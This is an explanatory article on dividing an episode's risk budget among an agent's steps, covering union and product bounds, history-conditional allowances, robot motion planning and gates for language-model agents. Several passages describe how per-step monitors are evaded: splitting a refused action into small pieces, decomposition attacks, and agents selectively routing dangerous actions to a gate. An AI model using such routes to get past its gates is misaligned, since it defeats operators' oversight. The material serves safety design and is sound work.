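# Dividing an Episode's Risk Budget Among the Steps of an Agent's Plan

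## What is a risk budget for an episode, and why are limits on single steps not enough?

A risk budget is the highest probability of harm that the operators of an automated agent will accept over one complete run. The agent may be a robot that plans its own path, or a language model that uses software tools to read files and run commands, and picks each action after looking at the results of the last. A run consists of many actions, and although the obvious place for a safety check is just before each one, the budget covers them all together. The operators therefore have to decide how much of it each action may use.

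Someone asks an agent that maintains a company's software to replace an old payment library, and 300 actions later the agent reports that the work is done. Everything from the request to the stop is one episode. Each action within it, such as opening a file, running the tests, changing a database table or deploying the new version, is a step. The company worries that the agent will delete customer records that nobody can restore. Such a deletion is the violation, and the company has to define it beforehand because the probability of harm is undefined until someone decides what counts as harm. If the company will accept a 1% chance of at least one such deletion per episode, its risk budget, δ, is 0.01. (One percent is high for lost customer records, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The share of δ that a single step may use is its step allowance. Risk allocation means choosing the allowances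 so that together they stay within δ.

A requirement that the probability of some bad event stay below a stated number is a chance constraint. For an episode of N steps it reads:

P(at least one violation in steps 1 to N) ≤ δ

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) sets this condition for language-model agents. The paper's example is a coding agent that repairs a production service and delegates parts of the job to other agents. Most of the work happens in a disposable copy of the code, where it can do no lasting damage. The risk enters when an agent on some branch of the work asks for permission to deploy or for access to a secret.

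Planners can rarely guarantee zero risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) explain in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that, whatever the plan, there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to push an aircraft or spacecraft out of its safe region. In their example, passengers fly a small automated aircraft from Provincetown to Bedford, past a storm and a no-fly zone, and want the probability of entering either to be at most 0.001%. A common alternative to setting such a limit is to attach a large penalty to a violation and let the planner trade it off against time and fuel. Ono and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee about the probability. Someone also has to guess the size of the penalty, and Wang and Gros (2022) note in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* that a high penalty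 can make the plan overcautious and a low one can make it dangerous.

Chance constraints are much older than these planners. Operations researchers developed chance-constrained programming, which is optimization under such constraints, in the late 1950s. By 2006, according to Ono and colleagues, researchers were splitting a constraint on a whole plan into equal constraints on its parts. In 2008, Ono and Williams let the constraints differ from part to part, which began risk allocation in robot planning.

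### How small risks compound

Suppose the company sets no budget for the episode and relies on a strict rule for steps: no action may carry more than a 0.1% chance of a violation. One in a thousand sounds careful. If all 300 steps carry exactly that risk, and the steps are independent, the chance of a clean episode is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.741

So the episode has a risk of about 26%, even though every step stayed within its limit. Ten steps use up almost all of a 1% budget. At 693 steps, a violation becomes more likely than not.

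The 26% is an illustration, since real steps are seldom independent, but a test with language-model agents found a similar gap between step figures and episode figures. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) used 984 recorded runs from each of two fairly small language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent does an ordinary task while instructions hidden in the tool results may redirect it toward an attacker's goal. Before each action, a gate either let the run continue or stopped it. The gate was tuned to keep the rate of harm per executed action under a limit, and the rate stayed under it. But at three of the four settings shown, the share of episodes with a harmful event was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

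The reason is that one harmful action among many harmless ones produces only a low rate of harmful steps. Yu and colleagues prove that no limit on that rate, however small, rules out frequent harm if episodes are long enough. For example, half of all 100-step episodes could contain one harmful action without the rate exceeding 1% in any episode. In the experiment, the gates also differed in their inputs, which may explain some of the difference between their results. The gate tuned on the step rate received only the proposed action, whereas the gates tuned on whole episodes, which did keep episode harm within the limit on average, also received earlier steps.

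*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports the same problem in a fleet of agents that shares a single limit on irreversible effects. Checks on single actions approved every action, but the fleet still exceeded the limit by a factor of up to 48.

### The union bound and the even split

To get from steps to the episode without assuming independence, one needs the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Write Aᵢ for the event that step i causes a violation, with all probabilities judged before the episode starts. Then:

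P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_N) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_N)

The proof uses the number of violations in an episode and an indicator that equals 1 if there is at least one violation and 0 otherwise.

1. The marker never exceeds the count: with no violation both are 0, and with one or more the marker is 1 and the count is at least 1.
2. Average both over all possible episodes: the average marker is the left-hand side above, and the average count is the right-hand side.

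The episode therefore satisfies its chance constraint if every step stays within its allowance and the allowances add up to no more than δ. The simplest division gives every step the same allowance, δ/N. For the software agent, that is 0.01/300, or about 0.0033% per step. This is one chance in 30,000, a thirtieth of the earlier limit of one in 1,000.

If the steps were independent, the exact equal allowance would be 0.00335% instead of 0.00333%, so at small budgets the union bound is only slightly stricter than independent steps require. It is much stricter than necessary when violations tend to occur together. In the earlier example of 300 steps at 0.1% each, the episode's risk is the full sum, 30%, if violations never occur twice in the same episode. If they only occur all at once, the risk is 0.1%. The union bound is 30% in both cases because it has to hold in both.

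Three hundred steps is a long run by current standards, though such runs do occur. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 runs of coding agents on public GitHub projects, up to September 2026. The runs that left a log averaged 45.6 tool calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. The median was 4 tool calls per request and 13 per session, which may include several requests, but one session in ten had more than 111. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, and the longest 1% of sessions had at least 1,438 tool calls.

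| Run | Steps | Risk of the whole run at 0.1% per step | Equal allowance under a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, one request, median (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| GitHub cloud agent, one run, average (Richards and colleagues) | 46 | 4.5% | 0.022% |
| Copilot, one session, 90th percentile (Liu and colleagues) | 111 | 10.5% | 0.009% |
| The software agent of the example | 300 | 26% | 0.0033% |
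| Claude Code or Codex, one session, 99th percentile (Zhu and colleagues) | 1,438 | 76% | 0.0007% |

The run lengths in the table are measured, except for the example's 300, and the average is rounded to a whole step. The 0.1% is an assumption, and a pessimistic one for most steps. About 40% of the tool calls that Richards and colleagues counted were file operations such as viewing, editing and searching, and viewing a file deletes nothing. A limit on single steps may therefore be enough for a short request. A budget matters more when a run is longer or has more steps that could do lasting damage.

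### A limit at every stage or on the whole mission

Control engineers make the same distinction in different terms. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish stage-wise from mission-wide constraints. A stage-wise constraint requires a vehicle to be in a safe state with probability at least s at each moment, considered separately, while a mission-wide constraint requires it to remain safe throughout the drive with probability at least S. They consider the mission-wide constraint more meaningful because it directly limits the risk of the whole drive. Stage-wise constraints are still used because they are easier to compute with. A mission-wide constraint involves probabilities over entire trajectories, which vastly outnumber states.

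A designer can try to secure the mission-wide constraint by means of stage-wise ones, and Wang and Gros work out what that takes. If each of N stages is unsafe with probability at most 1 − s, the union bound puts the probability of an unsafe moment anywhere in the mission at no more than N(1 − s). The mission is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − N(1 − s). Setting this to be at least S and solving for s gives their formula:

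s ≥ (N−1)/N + S/N

For the software agent, N = 300 and S = 1 − δ = 0.99. The formula gives 299/300 + 0.99/300 = 299.99/300, or about 0.999967. Each step must therefore be 99.9967% safe, which is equivalent to the earlier risk limit of one in 30,000 per step.

Most of that figure comes from the length of the mission, since the first term alone is 0.9967. If the company allowed half of all episodes to end in a violation, the formula would still set step safety at 99.83%. Even S = 0, which places no safety requirement on the mission, yields 99.67%. That last result would be absurd as a requirement. The formula gives a level of step safety that is sufficient to guarantee S in the worst case, and a mission may well reach S with less.

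### Why an even split comes close to a ban

Wang and Gros conclude that for long missions the formula in effect turns stage-wise limits into hard constraints, which allow no violations at all. How much this hinders an agent depends on how far it can reduce the risk of a step. A robot can usually reduce the risk of a collision by keeping farther from obstacles. If the error in its position follows a bell curve, holding the risk of hitting a wall under 1% takes a margin of about 2.3 standard deviations, and holding it under 0.0033% takes about 4. The robot takes a wider path and arrives later. A software agent about to change a live database often can't adjust its risk this way. It can make a backup or ask a human, but it must either make the change or not, and if the change carries a risk of one in a thousand, an allowance of one in 30,000 forbids it.

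The allowance is also hard to verify. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a type of action goes wrong less than once in 30,000 times, one would need roughly 90,000 trials without a failure. Few companies have changed their payment database that many times. A gate that requires such evidence will block nearly every action that matters, leaving the agent able to do little more than read files.

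An even split also wastes much of the budget. If 290 of the 300 steps only read files or run tests in a sandbox, it reserves almost 97% of the budget for steps that need very little of it and leaves the rest for the ten steps that could do damage. The natural remedy is to give steps unequal allowances. Robot planners set these by optimization, though Wang and Gros consider that approach computationally demanding and still conservative.

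Some of the caution remains however the budget is divided, because the union bound adds up violations as though each occurred in a different episode. A vehicle inside a storm at one moment will probably still be inside it at the next, and the sum counts both moments. Likewise, if the software agent has mistaken the live database for the test copy, its next twenty deletions may all be violations, which the union bound would count as twenty accidents instead of one.

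## When do step allowances add up to a bound on the whole episode?

The union bound is conservative, but it holds however the steps depend on each other. It only requires that each step's probability of a violation, judged before the episode starts, stay within that step's allowance. Other rules for combining allowances give a tighter bound or suit an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, but they need allowances that limit a different probability, one that takes different information into account.

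### Multiplying instead of adding

The earlier figure of 26% for 300 steps at 0.1% each came from multiplying the chances of surviving each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. That assumption fits language-model agents poorly because, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out, each step depends on the context that earlier steps have built up.

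The product can do without independence if the allowances limit the right probability. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, requires that the risk of step k stay within its allowance αₖ given that the episode has been clean so far:

P(violation at step k | no violation in steps 1 to k−1) ≤ αₖ

For the whole episode to be clean, step 1 must be clean, then step 2 given that step 1 was, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a clean episode is exactly the product of these conditional chances. Each factor is at least 1 − αₖ, and therefore:

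P(at least one violation) ≤ 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

At small budgets, the product bound is barely tighter than the sum. For three hundred allowances of 0.0033%, it is 0.995% instead of 1%. Li also proves that, for a fixed total, equal allowances give the tightest product bound, but when the total is 1%, any other division loosens it by at most 0.005 percentage points.

The product can understate an episode's risk. Suppose that each of 300 steps causes a violation in 0.1% of all episodes, and that no episode ever has two. The episode's risk is then 30%, but the product gives 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. The product is too low because a step is more likely to cause a violation when no earlier step has. Only 70.1% of episodes reach step 300 without a violation, and in those episodes the step's risk is 0.14% rather than 0.1%.

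The product bound holds with each step's ordinary average violation rate if violations tend to occur together in a strong sense that statisticians call association. Positive correlation between every pair of steps is not enough. Li constructs an example with three stages that each fail half the time and have a slight positive correlation between every pair. At least one stage fails in 96% of runs, whereas the product gives 87.5%.

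A designer can meet the condition by using a bound that holds in every situation the system might be in. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) does this for conversations with a language model. It groups the possible states into modes, requires a safety bound for each turn that holds in every state of a mode, and multiplies the bounds over the turns. The drawback is that every state in a mode is assigned the bound of the worst one.

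### When the agent chooses its steps as it goes

The sum and the product both assume a list of steps and allowances fixed in advance. A software agent has no such list, because the result of step 39 determines what step 40 will be. A sensible gate would also check step 40 before deciding how much of the budget that step may use. Before the episode starts, the risk of step 40 is an average over everything the step might be, from reading a log to dropping a table.

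Wang proves a version of the sum for this case. It has two conditions:

- When the gate approves step i, it sets an allowance aᵢ from the information available at that moment. The history-conditional risk, which is the probability that the step causes a violation given all of that information, must be at most aᵢ.
- In every possible run, the allowances must total no more than δ.

The probability of at least one violation is then at most δ, no matter how many steps there are or how they depend on each other.

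The proof combines the union bound with the tower property, which says that averaging a conditional probability over everything one might have learned gives the overall probability. Suppose the software agent is about to change a database table. In 90% of episodes it has found a recent backup, and the risk of an unrecoverable loss is 0.02%. In the other 10% it has found none, and the risk is 0.5%. The overall probability of a loss at this step is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.068%. The gate assigns an allowance of 0.02% or 0.5% depending on whether the agent has found a backup, and these allowances also average 0.068% across episodes, so the gate doesn't have to calculate the overall probability.

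The argument then takes four lines:

1. By the union bound, the episode's risk is at most the sum of the plain probabilities of a violation at each step.
2. By the tower property, each plain probability is the average of that step's history-conditional risk over all possible histories.
3. In every history that risk is at most the allowance, so the plain probability is at most the average allowance.
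4. The episode's risk is therefore at most the average total of the allowances. No run's total exceeds δ, so the average doesn't either.

If the run's length is not fixed in advance, the same argument holds for the first n steps, for any n, and therefore also in the limit. Steps that never happen count as having zero risk and zero allowance.

The last line depends only on the average total. An operator could let some runs use more than δ if others use less, and the bound over all episodes would still hold as long as the average is at most δ. Wang uses this weaker condition for planning ahead but limits each actual run to δ, which can be enforced with a running total.

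The condition on histories is the difficult one, because the history has to include whatever led the agent to pick this action. Wang gives an example in which half of the candidate actions are harmless and the other half carry a risk of 2r. A monitor that rates every candidate at r is right on average. But if the agent has some sign of which candidates are dangerous and sends only those to the gate, each approved action has a true risk of 2r, and the account deducts half of what it should. The theorem assumes the allowances are valid, so it can't correct this.

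### How much the sum overstates the risk

Suppose each of the software agent's 300 steps uses its full allowance of 0.0033%. The episode's risk is 1% if no two steps ever commit violations in the same episode, but only 0.0033% if a violation at one step always occurs with violations at all the others.

Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, measured how much of a risk budget goes unused under the union bound. They planned the motion of two masses joined by a spring and a damper, under random disturbances. Neither mass was supposed to cross a line at any of 20 time steps. When the plan was required to be safe 80% of the time, it was safe in 97.8% of 10,000 simulations. When the requirement was only 60%, it was safe in 95.8%. Both plans used about a tenth of the permitted risk. The planner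 had already optimized the division of the budget, with uneven shares allowed, so a better division would not have helped. The two plans also scored 13% and 22% worse on the planner's own objective than plans from a method that separates the noise into independent parts and multiplies their probabilities.

Using history-conditional risk can remove some of this waste when the agent gets feedback. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the software agent has mistaken the live database for the test copy, and that twenty deletions follow. Judged in advance, each deletion carries a risk of 0.1%, and the sum is 2%. But if the gate can confirm that the first deletion hit the test copy, the remaining nineteen carry almost no risk, and the total stays near 0.1%. (If the first deletion hit the live database, the violation has already happened, and later deletions can't change whether the episode contains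 at least one.) Without that confirmation, the gate has to set aside 0.1% for each of the twenty deletions.

### Subtracting the failures that coincide

Another way to tighten the sum is to measure how often failures coincide and subtract the overlap. Li examines this for language models that analyse network traffic in two stages. The first stage assigns the traffic to a category such as "denial of service", and the second identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage outputs a set of labels calibrated to include the true label with a stated frequency, and fails when that label is missing. The failures here are labelling errors, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful actions.

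With two stages, the risk of at least one failure is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q, where p₁ and p₂ are the stages' failure rates and q is the share of runs in which both fail. In Li's example, each stage fails 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.298, the average Li measured. Both stages then fail in 1.67% of runs, so the total risk is 8.33% rather than the 10% obtained by adding the two rates.

With three or more stages, the natural extension is to add up the failure rates and subtract the overlap of every pair. Li shows that this gives a lower bound on the risk, which is useless as a safety guarantee. An upper bound has to count every run with a failure at least once, and this calculation can miss some.

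| Stages that fail in the run | Count in the plain sum | Count after subtracting every pair | Count after subtracting the pairs in a spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | at least 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | at least 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | at least 1 |

A run in which three stages fail contains three failing pairs, so subtracting every pair removes the run from the total. If three stages always fail together, the calculation gives a risk of zero.

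The last column shows a valid alternative, which Hunter published in 1976. Each stage is drawn as a point, and lines connect all the points without forming a loop. This is a spanning tree, which has K − 1 lines for K stages. The bound is the sum of the stage risks minus the overlaps of the pairs joined by a line. Any group of j failing stages has at most j − 1 lines among them, so every run with a failure still counts at least once. If 300 steps always fail together, subtracting 299 overlaps from 300 equal risks leaves the risk of one step, which is correct. Every spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one.

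Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, estimated the collision risk of 100 robot paths planned without any safety margin and compared the estimates with simulations. The plain sum was off by 40.6 percentage points on average, and the best tree by 8.6. A simpler tree, which links each moment only to the next, was off by 10.3 points and took less than a tenth of the computing time.

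Even perfect data on how often each pair of stages fails together leaves some uncertainty about the episode's risk. At least one of Li's three stages fails in 96% of runs. Another set of three stages has the same individual failure rates and the same pairwise overlaps, but at least one of them fails in only 73% of runs. The spanning tree bound gives 96% for both sets, which is the highest risk consistent with the data.

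Li tested the correction on six language models and two datasets, with a budget of 10% split evenly between the two stages. An auditor who can see both stages' results on the same cases can count the cases in which either failed. After allowing for sampling error, this gave an upper bound of 8.6% on average, 13.7% tighter than the plain sum. Li also computed a modular certificate for operators who have separate figures for the two stages and their overlap. It was only 0.6% tighter on average, because it has to allow for error in three estimates instead of one.

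Even these gains depended on a large audit. With about 400 test cases on one dataset and 100 on the other, the direct count gave a bound of 12.4%, worse than with no correction. With 3,500 and 1,376 test cases, it gave the 8.6%, though five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset still didn't individually get below 10%.

Joint failures are hard to detect in long episodes because each step's allowance is so small. According to Li's analysis, if joint failures occur at rate q, an auditor needs about 3/q cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Two steps with allowances of 0.0033% can both fail in at most 0.0033% of episodes, so an auditor would need at least 90,000 recorded episodes to have that chance for a single pair. Li's experiments cover only two stages with allowances of 1.5% to 10% each, where joint failures are far easier to find.

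Measured overlap can also be an artifact. In an earlier version of Li's experiment, the correct label for the second stage was another name for the first stage's label. The correlation averaged 0.78, and the estimated gain was 37%. When the second stage had a separate task, the correlation fell to 0.30, with nearly all of that correlation coming from one dataset, and the estimated gain fell to 14%.

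The correlation that lowers the risk of at least one failure to 8.33% also raises the chance that both stages fail, from 0.25% to 1.67%. An operator who relies on a second check to catch what the first misses would therefore be worse off.

### What counts as a step?

A robot moves continuously, so its planner has to decide at which moments to check for a collision. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, show that this choice can determine the estimated risk. In the usual model of random disturbances, every point on a path carries at least some small risk ε of a collision. With k checkpoints, the sum of the risks is at least kε, which grows without limit as k increases, and the estimate from the product formula approaches 100%. With enough checkpoints, a planner using either formula would reject every path,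 including very safe ones.

The distortion is also large at ordinary settings. In one of Janson and colleagues' planning problems, the true collision risk was about 1%, but the sum gave 22.7% and the product 20.4%. A third estimate, which approximates the risk at each checkpoint given no collision so far, gave 2.0%. Using fewer checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate could then miss collisions between them. Janson and colleagues therefore simulate the whole path many times and count the collisions.

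Other researchers have looked for bounds that depend less on how closely the checkpoints are spaced. Patil and Tanaka found that the plain sum of the checkpoint risks quickly reached 100% as they added checkpoints, while the bound from a tree linking neighbouring moments loosened much more slowly. Their 2022 paper, *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, derived bounds for continuous time directly, and these were tighter than those computed from separate moments.

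The sum grows because it adds the probability of *being* in a collision at each checkpoint, and one collision can span many checkpoints. Using the probability of a *first* collision, given none so far, avoids this repeated counting. If a planner splits a step in two, the chance of getting through the whole step without a collision equals the chance of getting through the first half times the chance of then getting through the second. The product is the same however finely the planner splits the step. This is why the 2.0% estimate is much closer to the truth, although it still relies on approximations and can err in either direction.

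Tool calls vary in how much they do. An agent can delete a thousand files through a thousand calls or through one call that runs a script. If every call gets the same allowance, the separate calls get a thousand times as much as the script for the same deletions. And if the gate limits only the risk of each step, an agent can split an action that the gate would refuse into pieces small enough to pass. Adding up the risks of the pieces prevents this, provided that the risk estimates are sound.

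Even then, the number of calls can matter more than what they do. The argument about checkpoints applies to any risk estimator with a lowest possible score. If that score is 0.01%, a hundred calls use up a 1% budget even if they all only read files. The 1,438 calls of the very long coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded would add up to at least 14%.

Defining a step by its possible effects therefore makes more sense. In Wang's model, an action uses budget only if it could cause the harm the operator has defined, or if it gives the agent a permission that could. Work inside a sealed copy of the code uses none. A permission that lasts for some time needs an allowance that covers everything the agent might do with it, and a second attempt at a risky action needs a new allowance. Under this definition, the script should use about as much budget as the thousand calls combined, which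 is roughly the probability that the deletions destroy something irreplaceable.

### Harm from steps that are harmless on their own

A sequence of steps can be dangerous even when no single step looks dangerous. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a scientific research agent that queried a database of pathogen genomes, searched for the locations of antibiotic resistance genes, and then asked for a prediction of a protein's structure. A monitor that judged one call at a time approved all three. A second check, which compared the sequence of calls with known dangerous patterns, blocked the third call and steered the agent to a harmless organism. This check caught 78.8% of the tasks in which the monitor had approved every call but a language model judged the whole run unsafe.

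A history-conditional allowance covers such cases in principle. The violation counts against the step that completes it. *DreamGuard* (2026) similarly defines the first hazardous step of a run as the earliest one whose action would cause a concrete harmful outcome. The request for a protein structure is high-risk given the two calls before it, so it needs a large allowance, which the gate will probably refuse. The first two calls can keep small allowances. Wang's proof applies unchanged because it does not require any step to be dangerous by itself.

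A score computed from the proposed call alone can't make this distinction. Most requests for a protein structure are innocent, so the score is low, and it is equally low in the run that began with pathogen genomes. Such a score may be right on average over ordinary use. But that average no longer applies when an attacker changes the mix of runs by breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking calls, as in Wang's example of the monitor that rates every candidate at r. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) identifies these decomposition attacks as a weakness of defences that check single actions against rules.

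According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in commercial use nevertheless check each call on its own. One difficulty is that a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code runs to more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and rereading them all before every step is slow and expensive. Several guards from 2026 do use the history. *StepGuard* (2026) gives its guard model the user's request, the available tools, all earlier actions and results, and the proposed action. *DreamGuard* condenses the run so far into a compact internal state and updates it at each step. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reuses the agent's own internal activations, which adds between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per step, compared with 6.7 seconds for a rival approach that simulates possible next actions.

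Access to the history makes a valid allowance possible but doesn't guarantee one. The check in *SciTrace* missed about a fifth of the dangerous combinations, and an account that relied on it would have deducted too little for those. An attacker can also spread the calls over several episodes, so that no single episode's history contains the full combination.

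## How do robot planners divide the budget, and what does an uneven split gain?

*Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) explains risk allocation with the example of a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible but accepts at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but saves no time on a straight, where it is just as dangerous. A good driver therefore takes most of the permitted risk at the corners and keeps well away from the walls elsewhere.

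Their planner works in two stages. The upper stage divides the risk budget among the steps. The lower stage turns each step's allowance into a safety margin along the walls and looks for the best path that stays outside the margins. The lower stage involves no probabilities, so an ordinary path planner can solve it quickly. Most of the difficulty is in the upper stage, because the planner can evaluate a division only by the path it produces.

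### How an allowance becomes a safety margin

The planner works with a nominal path, which is the one the vehicle would follow if nothing disturbed it. The vehicle's actual position at each step scatters around that path. Suppose the scatter at step i is Gaussian (a bell curve), with standard deviation σᵢ in the direction of the wall. The chance of being beyond the wall is then at most δᵢ exactly when the nominal path keeps at least this distance from it:

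mᵢ = σᵢ × z(δᵢ)

Here z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ (√2 × erf⁻¹(1 − 2δ), where erf is the error function). It is 2.33 for a risk of 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 3.72 for 0.01%, so each tenfold cut in risk adds only 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations to the distance. A planner can therefore take nearly all of the risk allowance from a step that benefits little from it, and widen that step's margin only slightly.

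Ono and Williams calculate σᵢ before planning, which they can do because the scatter in their model doesn't depend on the path. The scatter grows over time as disturbances add up, unless the vehicle corrects its course. Ono and colleagues include such corrections in their 2013 planner. A large correction may require more than the engine or rudder can deliver, so they set aside part of the budget for that event too. If a step has several walls, each gets its own allowance.

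### Iterative Risk Allocation

To divide the budget, Ono and Williams developed an algorithm called Iterative Risk Allocation:

1. Give every step the same allowance, δ/N.
2. Convert the allowances into margins and find the best path outside them.
3. Check where the path touches a margin. At those steps the constraint is active, which means that the allowance is holding the plan back. At the other steps the constraint is inactive, and the actual risk rᵢ is below the allowance.
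4. Reduce the allowance of each inactive step from δᵢ to αδᵢ + (1 − α)rᵢ. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, a step gives up 70% of the allowance it isn't using.
5. Share out the freed allowance equally among the active steps.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

For example, an underwater vehicle mapping the seabed should travel as low as possible, with at most a 1% chance of hitting the bottom over three steps. The seabed's height is 0 metres at the first step, 4 metres at the second, where there is a ridge, and 1.5 metres at the third. The vehicle's height has a standard deviation of 1 metre at every step, and it can climb or dive by at most 2 metres between steps. Let α be 0.3.

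Under the even split, every step has an allowance of 0.333% and a margin of 2.71 metres. The vehicle must therefore cross the ridge at a height of 6.71 metres. Since it can only change height by 2 metres per step, it can't be lower than 4.71 metres at the steps just before and after the ridge. At those steps it is farther from the seabed than the margin requires, so the actual risk is about 0.0001% at the first step and 0.066% at the third.

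In the first round, the planner takes 0.233 percentage points from the first step and 0.187 from the third and gives both amounts to the ridge. This raises the ridge's allowance to 0.754% and shrinks its margin to 2.43 metres, so the whole path can drop. The third step's smaller allowance increases its margin to 2.98 metres, and the new path touches that margin. In the second round, only the first step has any allowance to spare. The planner takes 0.070 points from it and splits them equally between the other two steps.

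| | First step | Ridge | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance, even split | 0.333% | 0.333% | 0.333% |
| Distance from seabed | 4.71 m | 2.71 m | 3.21 m |
| Allowance after one round | 0.100% | 0.754% | 0.146% |
| Distance from seabed | 4.43 m | 2.43 m | 2.98 m |
| Allowance after two rounds | 0.030% | 0.789% | 0.181% |
| Distance from seabed | 4.41 m | 2.41 m | 2.91 m |

The average distance from the seabed falls from 3.5 metres to 3.3 and then to 3.2. After two rounds it is about a centimetre above the lowest average that any division of this budget allows.

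A round can't make the plan worse. Each inactive step keeps a little more allowance than the old path uses, and each active step gains some, so the old path is still permitted and the planner only replaces it with a better one. The algorithm stops once every constraint is active, because no step then has any allowance to spare. Ono and Williams point out that the final division may not be the best one. They also observed that with a larger α the algorithm finished in fewer rounds but gave a worse result.

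### What the experiments found

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle above the real seabed of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as low as possible for 20 steps of five seconds each, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. Ono and colleagues later ran a test in which a vehicle had to get around a square obstacle in ten steps, using as little control effort as possible, with at most a 1% chance of a collision. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times and averaged the results. In both tests they estimated the actual failure rates by simulating each plan many times.

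| Test | Method | Actual failure rate | Cost of the plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, 5% budget | Ellipsoidal relaxation | under 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
| | Iterative Risk Allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| | Particle Control | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481 s |
| Obstacle, 1% budget | Even split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| | Optimised split | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
| | Optimised split with course corrections | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
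| | Particle Control | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

Particle Control draws a sample of possible disturbances and looks for a plan that fails in a small enough share of them, without dividing the risk budget among steps. Its plans scored best on the planning objective in both tests, but they broke the risk limit, because a plan that suits 20 or 100 sampled disturbances may fail under many others. Larger samples soon become impractical. With 300 samples, one obstacle problem took about 77 minutes, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

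In the seabed test, Iterative Risk Allocation lowered the vehicle's average altitude by 44% compared with ellipsoidal relaxation. This figure overstates the gain from an uneven split, because ellipsoidal relaxation is more cautious than a plain even split under the union bound. The obstacle test is a cleaner comparison. The optimised split lowered the objective that the planner minimises by 7%, or by 8% with course corrections, and did better in all 100 runs. However, it took much longer to compute. Ono and colleagues write that it took about twice as long, but their reported times are longer by factors of 60 and 130.

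A saving of 7% is modest given how much the risk rose. The even split left 98% of the budget unused, while the optimised split used nearly all of it, so the vehicle was about 43 times as likely to hit the obstacle. Both plans met the limit. An uneven split therefore makes a plan more useful within a given limit, but usually less safe. An operator who prefers safety can instead use an uneven split to keep the same path under a smaller budget. In the seabed example, the risks along the first path add up to only 0.40%, so the operator could lower the budget from 1% to 0.4%.

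How much of its budget an optimised plan uses depends on whether violations coincide. On another course with obstacles, Ono and colleagues set budgets of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, and the actual failure rates were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. In the spring-and-damper test by Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, the optimised plans used only about a tenth of the permitted risk. Optimising the split puts the unused risk from idle steps to use, but it can't recover the part of the budget that is lost because the union bound counts the same accident several times.

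Obstacles also make planning harder, because the planner has to decide on which side to pass each one. Ono and colleagues search through these choices, optimise the allowances for each promising combination, and discard a branch of the search once even an optimistic estimate of its cost exceeds the cost of the best plan so far. The computing time still grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. Their full planner, which also chooses the timing of a trip, took between one and six and a half minutes to plan simulated air-taxi flights, which they considered acceptable for a plan made before take-off. It cut the chance of entering a no-fly zone to below 0.003%, from between 23% and 37% with a planner that ignored uncertainty, but the flights cost 12% to 14% more.

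### Equal benefit and the price of risk

Iterative Risk Allocation takes allowance only from steps that aren't using it, but a better division may require taking some from a step that does use it and giving it to one that would benefit more.

Let bᵢ be the amount by which the plan's cost would fall per unit of extra allowance at step i. If b is larger at a corner than on a straight, the planner can move a small allowance ε from the straight to the corner. The total stays the same, and the cost falls by about (b_corner − b_straight) × ε. The planner can keep doing this until b is equal at both steps. At the best division, b is therefore the same at every step that has an allowance, and no larger at any step that has none.

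For Gaussian margins, the benefit has a simple formula:

bᵢ = cᵢσᵢ / φ(zᵢ)

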